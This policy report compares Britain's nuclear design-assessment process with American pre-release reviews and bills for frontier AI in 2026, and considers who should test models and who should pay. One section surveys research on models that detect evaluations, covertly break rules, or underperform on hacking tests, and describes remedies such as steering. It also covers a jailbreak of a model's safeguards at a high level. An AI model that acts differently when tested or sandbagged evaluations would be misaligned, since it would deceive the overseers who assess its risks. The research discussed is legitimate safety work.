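Salvador says his scheme would work equally well whether the regulator was new or part of an existing department. Either would need a new Act of Congress because, as Mark and Scher point out, no federal agency has the authority to restrict frontier models in general. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency must show that Congress clearly authorised it to regulate a matter of great economic or political importance, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers.

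A new regulator might also be slow. Before issuing an important rule, it would normally have to allow up to 90 days for a White House office to review the draft, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to another 90 days for a second review. It would need separate clearance for the forms it used to collect information from developers. Mark and Scher list steps for this clearance that take 208 days, followed by a final review of about 60 days. They want Congress to exempt the regulator from much of this procedure. Otherwise, a requirement based on a particular test could be out of date soon after it took effect.

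Freedom of speech is a less obvious obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but probably not weights, which only machines can read. They also expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help. If a court saw a licence as a restriction on speech, it would treat the licence as a "prior restraint", a government control on speech before it happens. A licensing scheme can survive a court challenge on these grounds if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to the courts, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. A scheme that regulated only the time, place or manner of speech would not need these safeguards.

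Tests for dangerous information could face a stricter standard. A rule against a model explaining how to make a biological weapon depends on what the model writes, so a court might uphold it only if it was narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. Mark and Scher think the government could win. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher suggest basing the tests on companies' own safety frameworks to show that the restriction is narrow. But companies can rewrite those frameworks, so the regulator would have to adopt a fixed version.

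These safeguards fit poorly with approval regulation. A regulator that cannot yet write complete safety requirements will struggle to provide the clear standards that a court expects. Salvador, like Buhl and colleagues, would also put the burden of proof on the developer to show that its model is safe, whereas a court might require the government to show why the model should stay off the market. Congress could perhaps satisfy both demands by requiring the developer to produce the evidence and the regulator to defend any refusal before a judge.

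A process modelled on GDA alone would probably avoid most of this litigation, because it would not bind the developer.

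## The American pre-release reviews of 2026: voluntary in form

The United States set up a non-binding review of frontier models in June 2026 by presidential order, without new legislation. Ten days later, the government used its binding export control powers to force a model off the market. Developers have since had reason to question whether the review is voluntary in practice.

### The order of 2 June

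American agencies were already testing models by agreement with the developers. Pressure to do more grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would run the tests, some in classified facilities, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

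President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS News quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, and the signed version allows 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days.

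That version is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create two things, one of which was a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered.

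The other was a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30-day limit covers only the time before the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

Under the order, none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. The order also gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

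### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help.

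At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to block every foreign national's access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the directive, but Reuters obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays Reuters' account that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts could be true if the letter named the likely adversaries without describing a technical fault.

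Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same code. This account comes from one party to the dispute, but the government offered no public evidence against it.

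The legal basis is also partly inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never before used one to cut off every foreign national worldwide from a product.

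Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model.

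The government had helped to test Fable 5 before release, but that did not protect Anthropic three days later. ONR must also reconsider a DAC if new information casts doubt on it, but a reactor vendor would normally receive a graded question and have time to propose a resolution plan. Acting faster may be justified with AI because people can misuse a released model within minutes, so an emergency power to suspend a model is reasonable. But no published standard set out when the government would use that power.

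### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explained that OpenAI was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government about their participation. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Press accounts give the government a larger role. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved about 20 companies. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, drawing on The Information, described the government approving customers one by one. Government approval would matter because a company that only shares a list can still choose who is on it.

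On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### What the reviewers did

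The public record of the tests is thin, and most of it comes from the companies.

| | What reviewers tested | Time | Access | What became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, before launch | Safeguards | Several weeks, shared among many testers | Not specified | Anthropic's summary |
| Fable 5, during the controls | The old and new safeguards | At most 18 days | Not specified | Anthropic's report that CAISI found both sets "extraordinarily strong" |
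| GPT-5.6, during the preview | Not specified | At most 13 days for the additional tests | OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions | OpenAI's own system card; one source's account of the government's tests |
| Covered models under the June order | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | "Access to covered frontier models", on confidential terms | The order, but not the threshold or the framework |

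Neither the order nor the companies' announcements specify whether the government's testers can examine a model's weights or use a version without safeguards. Both kinds of access would affect how much a test can find, because a tester who can only use the finished product may mistake a good filter for a lack of dangerous ability. Anthropic has since promised designated agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power for the tests.

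### What has happened since August

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

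The testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records under freedom-of-information law. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

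The testing centre has become less independent. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to sources cited in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

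In Britain, ministers choose which reactor designs to put forward, but ONR judges them and publishes its reasons. If the staff who test an AI model report to the president's office, technical findings are harder to distinguish from political ones.

### Is this licensing without a statute?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the reviews amount to licensing. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but says the president now in effect sets the standards for new models, decides who gets them early and controls when the public can have them, all without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. On this view, the export controls are an implicit threat behind every later request.

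Conner is also concerned about abuse. With secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's release while approving a rival's. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk. Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including mandatory disclosure and court review.

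Criticism also came from the libertarian Cato Institute, where Londoño (2026) objected to the decision to keep the framework private.

The government replies that the companies decide. The official who denied clearing GPT-5.6 said that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies", and pointed to the order's ban on compulsory licensing. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) records that when Trump signed the order, the White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models.

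There is also a practical case for the arrangement. The administration reportedly wanted the staggered launch so that intelligence agencies could spot threats before hostile governments had the model. Those agencies know things about foreign hackers that a developer does not, and a developer could easily train a model to pass a published hacking test. The 13-day delay was also short compared with the months that Mark and Scher expect a new American regulator to spend on a single rule.

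The official's denial is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and withdrew it 18 days later, so the model was legally subject to licensing during that time. For GPT-5.6, the denial is formally correct, since no public evidence shows that OpenAI was legally required to wait. But the term "licensing system" also suggests more order than the evidence supports. A licence applicant normally knows what to submit, which test to pass and who will decide, whereas developers in June knew only that the government could stop a release and had asked them to cooperate.

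Britain's experience suggests how much the power to block a release matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The companies may have had other reasons, but the institute cannot block a release if they refuse.

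### Two voluntary reviews compared

GDA is voluntary too, and in both countries the state holds a stronger power in reserve. Britain has the site licence, with its published conditions, and the United States has export control.

| Feature | GDA | American review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | ONR publishes its safety principles and guidance | Classified threshold and unpublished framework |
| Scope | Normally 22 safety and security topics, plus environmental effects | Hacking ability, under the June order |
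| Version assessed | A frozen design reference, with rules for changes | No published rule |
| Questions | Three grades, with a resolution plan for the more serious two | No published grades |
| Time | An indicative four years, now being shortened | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Result | A DAC, an interim DAC or a refusal | No published form of decision |
| Reports | Assessment reports, serious questions and the vendor's plans | None from the testing centre while the pause lasts |
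| Challenge | The vendor can ask for a review of a decision | No enforceable right under the order |

The last row is worse for developers than it looks, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual statutory route for challenging federal agencies in court. A company would have mainly constitutional arguments.

Some secrecy is justified, because an AI regulator should keep its test questions private and a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers. But these reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret. The government could publish which subjects it tests, what kind of access it needs, how it grades problems and how a company can contest a decision. After each review, it could issue a short letter giving the fingerprint of the model's weights, the number of days of testing and any unresolved issues. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based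 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions.

Grades would have been particularly useful in June. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for jailbreaks, and the current proposal scores each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
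- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily somebody else could find it

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. Under ONR's approach, it might have merited a Regulatory Observation, with Fable 5 still on sale while Anthropic improved the filter. If the government had evidence that the technique let Fable 5 do something other models could not, a Regulatory Issue and a suspension would have been easier to defend. A scale written by the companies could not settle such disputes unless the government agreed to it, but it would at least show where the company and the government disagreed.

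### Models that recognise tests

In any test before release, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and better procedures would not remove this weakness.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured the first half of the problem in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from standard tests and others from real use, including records of AI agents at work. They then asked models how likely each prompt or transcript was to be a test.

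Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing tests from real examples, which means that, given one of each, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both humans and models spotted tests more easily in transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than in transcripts of chats. This is awkward for regulators because the behaviour that worries them most, such as hacking, often takes the form of a long task.

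The study relied on direct questions, so it does not show that models think about tests unprompted or act on a suspicion that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of both. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. After training, the rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the drop.

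Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem with the plant itself, because a cooling pump delivers the same flow whether or not somebody is assessing it. Engineers can correct for a test that used the wrong pressure or temperature, and they can investigate a company that may have hidden a bad result. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests because people had designed them to, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too.

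The American reviews are only partly vulnerable to models that detect when they are being tested. Some of the safeguards they examine are separate filters, which work whether or not the main model detects a test. But a model that recognised a test of its hacking ability could underperform, and the testers would underestimate that ability. Tests for deception, the problem reported in the GPT-6.1 Astra model that OpenAI shelved, are even more vulnerable.

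Testers have several partial remedies for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. They can build tests from real conversations and working software, which give fewer clues. They can also read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions a test, although a model may detect signs of one without mentioning them.

A third method alters a model's internal activity as it runs, to suppress its belief that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write computer code in a particular style only when it believed it was in a test. When they suppressed that belief, the model wrote code as it would for real users, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model, so they knew what to look for. A government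 tester would not have that knowledge, and would need access to the model's internal workings even to try the method.

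## American and British proposals: who would approve models and who would pay

The American reviews of 2026 had no dedicated statute, and members of Congress spent the second half of the year trying to write one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who should do the testing and whether a developer must wait for the result. A Senate bill from 2025 and a draft by Anthropic propose two other arrangements.

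| Proposal | What triggers a review | Who reviews | What the government could block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The developer's size, then a timetable | Private assessors with a government licence | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | A plan to release an advanced model | Private assessors | Any advanced model without approval |
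| SAFE AI Act, draft of late 2026 | A plan to use a model, even inside the company | Government evaluators who work inside the company | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Training computation above a threshold | The Energy Department | A model whose developer has not taken part in the tests |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Developing frontier models | Private assessors who certify themselves | A model that a federal court agrees to block |

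### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing a much longer discussion draft, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), regulates companies more than models. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it when it releases the model. Heavier duties depend on the company's finances over the previous three years:

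- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it has followed the framework.
- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence, to judge whether the framework is good enough.

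The IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. This process resembles ONR's resolution plans, but on a much shorter timetable. The developer can release a model without waiting for any of these steps, so the IVO's work is closer to ONR's supervision of a licensed operator than to GDA.

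The IVO also applies a looser test than ALARP. A developer passes if its precautions are good enough that the expected benefits of the model outweigh the catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass even if its developer declined to add a cheap safeguard, which ALARP would not allow.

The Commerce Secretary would stop a model by issuing an emergency order. There must be an imminent danger of a catastrophe, which the bill defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

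Every order must describe the danger and state what would get the order lifted. Anthropic complained in June that its export-control letter gave no such details. But courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the controls on Fable 5 did, would probably end before a judge could consider it.

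The bill would also make these orders the government's only lawful way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might rule out another directive like June's, although officials could argue that the bill did not apply because their concern was foreign espionage.

Trahan has since revised the bill. In December, Obernolte was still discussing it with her but had not formally joined the new version. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

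### Approval or testing before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This process would be similar to GDA, but it would be mandatory and private assessors would examine the model. A regulator that relies on private assessors needs enough expertise to notice when they are wrong.

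Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

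The draft also lets the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a stated level of human oversight over the company's research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Their main criticism is that, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. FRONTIER is hardly faster, since it gives the department 180 days to write its rules for IVOs and then gives very large developers a year from the first suitable licence to hire one.

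Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would create a testing programme in the Energy Department (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*) and require developers above a computation threshold to submit their models before release. The models would not have to pass, so the government could find evidence that a model was dangerous, but the bill would not let it block the release. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

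Advocacy groups have also pressed for a stronger law. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), they asked for safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a guarantee that states could go further. The same month, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that included a power to block models but would have overridden state AI laws.

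### Anthropic's draft

The draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Like FRONTIER, it would require outside assessors to examine developers' models and practices. But according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the assessors would not need a licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

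To block a model, the department would have to make its case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the assessors. The court would have to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

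There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge. After June's export controls, Anthropic would understandably rather argue its case before a court than before the department that imposed them. But a court with no background in the case may take weeks to understand the evidence, and people would be using the model in the meantime. FRONTIER lets the department act first and justify itself afterwards. A better compromise might be to keep FRONTIER's provisional order but have a judge review it after a few days.

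Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

### When an update counts as a new model

The July text of FRONTIER defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if that change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The change might be publishing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model or adding a feature. The definition is nearly circular, because a developer has to judge whether a change needs an assessment to find out whether it must report one. The department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

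Under FRONTIER, a developer that substantially modified a model would have to publish a new report by the time it released the change. The department could also order an extra assessment. If a model gained an unexpected ability or changed materially, and the IVO concluded that its last favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to say so within seven days. None of these requirements would delay the update, whereas Westinghouse needed the regulators' agreement for its more significant changes to the AP1000.

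An emergency order against a model also covers fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions, and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise a developer could avoid the order by changing a few weights. But the order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone who had downloaded published weights and had no connection with the developer might not be bound.

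A rule on which updates count as releases matters much more under MONITOR than under FRONTIER, because MONITOR would make developers wait for approval. If every change counted, the regulator would have to approve new system prompts every few days. But a developer could keep improving an approved model without further approval if only models with new names counted. Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover which updates would count under MONITOR or SAFE.

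A regulator could borrow from SAFE's limits on growth and approve a margin of extra capability along with the model, as in Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical safety case.

### The British argument about models and uses

In Britain the main argument has been over whether to regulate models at all. The government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed to regulate the uses of AI through existing regulators. A medical regulator would deal with AI that reads scans, and a financial regulator with AI that decides on loans. The same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and these regulators understand how AI would be used in their own fields.

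Regulating AI by use works poorly for general-purpose models. A bank can test how a model handles loan applications, but it cannot correct a fault in the model's training. Some of the worst dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, fall outside any regulated industry. In its February 2024 consultation response, the British government acknowledged that regulating by use could miss risks from highly capable general-purpose systems, and set out a case for eventually placing binding requirements on their developers.

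Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised such requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim more cautiously. By the end of 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill, although more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would create an AI authority and make businesses open their AI systems to auditors it accredits.

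GDA suggests a way for Britain to partly avoid this choice. One regulator could assess a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards once, as ONR does with a reactor design, and medical and financial regulators could then decide whether a product built on it was good enough for their purposes. This would save those regulators effort only if they could see the assessment, which developers may want to keep confidential.

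### How a reactor vendor pays

ONR charges the vendor for the cost of its GDA review, an arrangement known as cost recovery. Before ONR starts work, the vendor signs an agreement to pay. The charges cover ONR's staff time, outside experts (as on the UK HPR1000), and any research ONR needs to confirm the vendor's claims.

Paying for the assessment gives the vendor no control over the result. ONR decides what to examine and chooses the contractors, who report to ONR. The vendor owes the same for a day's work whether or not the inspector finds a serious fault. If a vendor stops paying, as Westinghouse did when it suspended its assessment in 2011, the assessment stops.

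Westinghouse paid £11.5 million for almost 6,000 days of ONR's time in the closing phase of the AP1000 assessment. That is a little over £1,900 a day, or about £260 an hour for a 7.4-hour day. The closing phase took about a fifth of the staff time for the whole assessment, so at the same rate all the staff time would have cost about £58 million. If outside experts added the same proportion throughout as in the closing phase, the total would be about £70 million. This excludes the Environment Agency's charges and the cost of the vendor's own work, which was probably much larger.

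The British government sometimes gives vendors money that they can use to pay the regulator. Its Future Nuclear Enabling Fund awarded £33.6 million to support the BWRX-300 and about £30 million to support Holtec's SMR-300, partly so that the two companies could go through GDA.

### Three ways to pay for an AI review

An AI regulator could bill the developer, as ONR does. Alternatively, the developer could pay a private auditor, or the public could pay for a government institute.

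FRONTIER mostly relies on private auditors. The developer hires both the yearly auditor and the IVO. The July text lets the government charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Supervising the IVOs would need money from elsewhere, and the text does not authorise a budget for it. The text creates the official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in its list of definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* identifies this weakness.

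MONITOR also uses private assessors, so developers would presumably pay them. Anthropic's draft has the same basic arrangement with less supervision. Without a new law, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

SAFE and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would use government testers, apparently at public expense. The discussion draft behind FRONTIER would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, also publicly funded, grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million.

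At ONR, official inspectors do the assessment and send the applicant an itemised bill. None of the five American proposals is known to copy this arrangement, which is surprising because it would answer a complaint against each of them. The inspectors would not compete for the developer's business, and Congress would not have to fund them every year.

### A GDA-sized bill for an AI model

A developer that had to pay as much as Westinghouse would pay nearly £100 million today, or about $130 million at $1.30 to the pound. This is £70 million adjusted for the roughly 40% rise in British prices since the AP1000's closing phase.

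Salvador put the cost of training a model at the 10²⁶ threshold at over $150 million in 2024. That year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. FRONTIER's threshold for a very large developer is a third comparison, but it covers all AI development over three years rather than a single model.

An AI review would also be far shorter than GDA. The second row of the table assumes that 40 inspectors, about as many as worked on the detailed assessment of the UK HPR1000, spend 30 calendar days on one model. That would take 840 working days in total and cost about $3 million at ONR's rate, with the same allowance for inflation.

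| Charge for the review | Share of a $150 million training run | Share of a $1 billion training run | Share of $10 billion of development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $130 million (a full GDA) | 87% | 13% | 1.3% |
| $3 million (40 inspectors for 30 days) | 2% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

AI specialists cost more than nuclear inspectors, and the tests need computing power. Even if these expenses tripled the charge to $9 million, it would be less than 1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

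Waiting for approval would usually cost a developer more than the fee. A company at FRONTIER's revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day. If a 30-day delay cost it a tenth of its sales over that period, it would lose about $14 million, over four times the basic fee. A developer should therefore be willing to pay for extra inspectors if they make the review faster. American drug companies accepted a similar arrangement in 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge application fees and the agency committed to review times. The fee for a new drug with clinical data is now over $4 million.

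### Auditors who depend on their clients

A developer that hires its own auditor can also replace it. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, predicts auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

FRONTIER addresses some of this. A yearly auditor and its client may not have a financial interest in each other, and the client may not make payment depend on the result. The government must write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding. An IVO can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the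 industry.

These rules would help, but an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result still has a reason to keep its client happy. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen stood to lose $52 million a year if Enron went elsewhere, which gave it a reason to approve the accounts even without a bonus for doing so. An IVO might have only two or three possible clients, since few companies meet the definition of a very large developer, and losing one could close it down. The yearly official report could expose an auditor that had become too lenient, but perhaps only after it had approved several models.

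Supporters expect competition to have the opposite effect. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that he wants a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, IVOs would be held accountable mainly through their licences. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue an IVO that had assessed the model unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

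The simplest improvement would be for the regulator to choose the IVO. Very large developers would pay into a common fund, and the regulator would assign each developer an IVO and replace it every few years. An IVO would then gain nothing from the developer by being lenient, and might lose its next assignment. Private firms could still compete on the quality of their tests.

A regulator that bills developers directly also depends on the industry for its income. ONR gets nearly all its income this way, but a reactor vendor cannot choose a more lenient regulator, and ONR has many other nuclear sites to charge. An AI regulator funded by five developers would be more vulnerable if the review were voluntary, because one developer's withdrawal could remove a fifth of its income. If the review were compulsory, a developer could withdraw only by not releasing its model.

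Billing by the day also gives a regulator little reason to finish quickly. Fingleton's complaints about disproportionate nuclear requirements suggest this danger is real, though he does not blame the charges. A fixed fee with a deadline would put some of the pressure to finish on the regulator.

A publicly funded institute avoids these problems but depends on politicians instead, as the pause in the American testing centre's reports showed. Unless it has legal powers, it also depends on developers agreeing to share their models.

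### Small firms and scarce experts

A fee of $3 million would matter little to the largest developers but could stop a start-up. FRONTIER deals with this by exempting smaller companies from the expensive duties. A regulator that charged fees could waive them for a small company's first application, as the Food and Drug Administration does. It could also let the company reuse earlier assessments, so that a start-up that fine-tuned an approved model would pay only for a review of its changes.

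However, financial thresholds can exempt companies that build powerful models. FRONTIER counts a developer as very large only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test. A company that had spent $20 billion on a powerful model but earned only $4 billion in revenue over three years would not need an IVO. Its model might be as dangerous as a rival's, and its lack of revenue might make it more eager to release the model. If the aim is to protect small firms, the spending test is enough on its own.

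Finding qualified reviewers may be harder than finding the money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to pass a review before release is binding only to the extent that the reviewing agency has the staff and tools to keep up. If five developers each submitted six models a year, and each review took 840 working days of staff time, the regulator would need 25,200 working days a year, or about 115 full-time inspectors. Many qualified people already work for the companies under review, at salaries that a government department would struggle to match.

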